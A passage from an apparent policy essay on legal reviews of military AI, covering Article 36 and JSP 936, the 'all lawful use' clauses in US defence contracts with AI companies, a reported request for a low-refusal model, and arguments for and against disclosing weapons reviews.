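Sari and Evans point out that many companies now develop military AI with private money before a government is involved. Article 36 does not bind these companies, so the first legal review may come when the product is almost finished. If the review finds a serious problem, the ministry must choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. JSP 936 tells companies to get their own legal advice, but Sari and Evans argue that only the state can decide what its IHL duties require. The ministry could give bidders its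 interpretations and requirements before they start building.

### "Lawful use" in US contracts

In 2026, the US defence department pressed AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the department labelled the company a security risk, and a federal judge called this retaliation. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language.

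OpenAI accepted a version of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses:

| Subject | Published wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" | Who decides whether a disputed use is lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy "requires human control" | When law or policy requires it |
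| Testing | Systems must "perform as intended in realistic environments" | Whether the intended performance is lawful |

Finding enemy vehicles is a lawful purpose, but a particular strike on one may be unlawful. The first clause therefore does not show that the model is accurate enough for its users to comply with the rule on distinction. The second clause depends on other documents, such as Directive 3000.09, and people may disagree about whether the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" amount to human control.

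As further protections, OpenAI says it provides the model only through the cloud, runs the safety software itself, involves staff with security clearance in the work, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. However, the published clause on weapons gives a date only for the directive, not for the law and policy requiring human control.

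Outsiders can check little of this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle obtained after a lawsuit. Many of the pages were heavily redacted. One document included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a government lawyer confirmed this document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The public therefore cannot be sure which text is in force. A low refusal rate is not unlawful in itself, since a model may refuse lawful requests, but a reviewer would need to know which requests the model no longer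 refuses.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Buchan observes that secrecy can make legal reviews uneven and lead people to doubt whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. Disclosing the reviews would let outside lawyers and engineers look for missing claims, as the reviewer of an assurance case does, and would help states learn from one another. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and define best practices together. JSP 936 calls for as much transparency as security allows.

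The case against disclosure is strongest for test results. An enemy who read the "remaining doubt" column in the first table would know to move its convoys at night or in the rain. Publication could also expose suppliers' trade secrets, and reviewers might write less frankly if they expected the public to read their doubts.

These objections do not justify keeping everything secret. An armed force could usually publish its procedure, its legal interpretations and the rank of the person who decides on proportionality without helping an enemy to deceive the cameras. One exception would be a rule that the system nominates only marked army lorries, because an enemy who learns of it may paint over the markings.

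Security-cleared inspectors from outside the armed force could read the complete reviews and report to the legislature. Each year, they could publish how many systems the reviewers approved, restricted or rejected, without describing any system's weaknesses. If ten years of figures showed no restrictions or rejections, legislators would have good reason to ask how thorough the reviews were.
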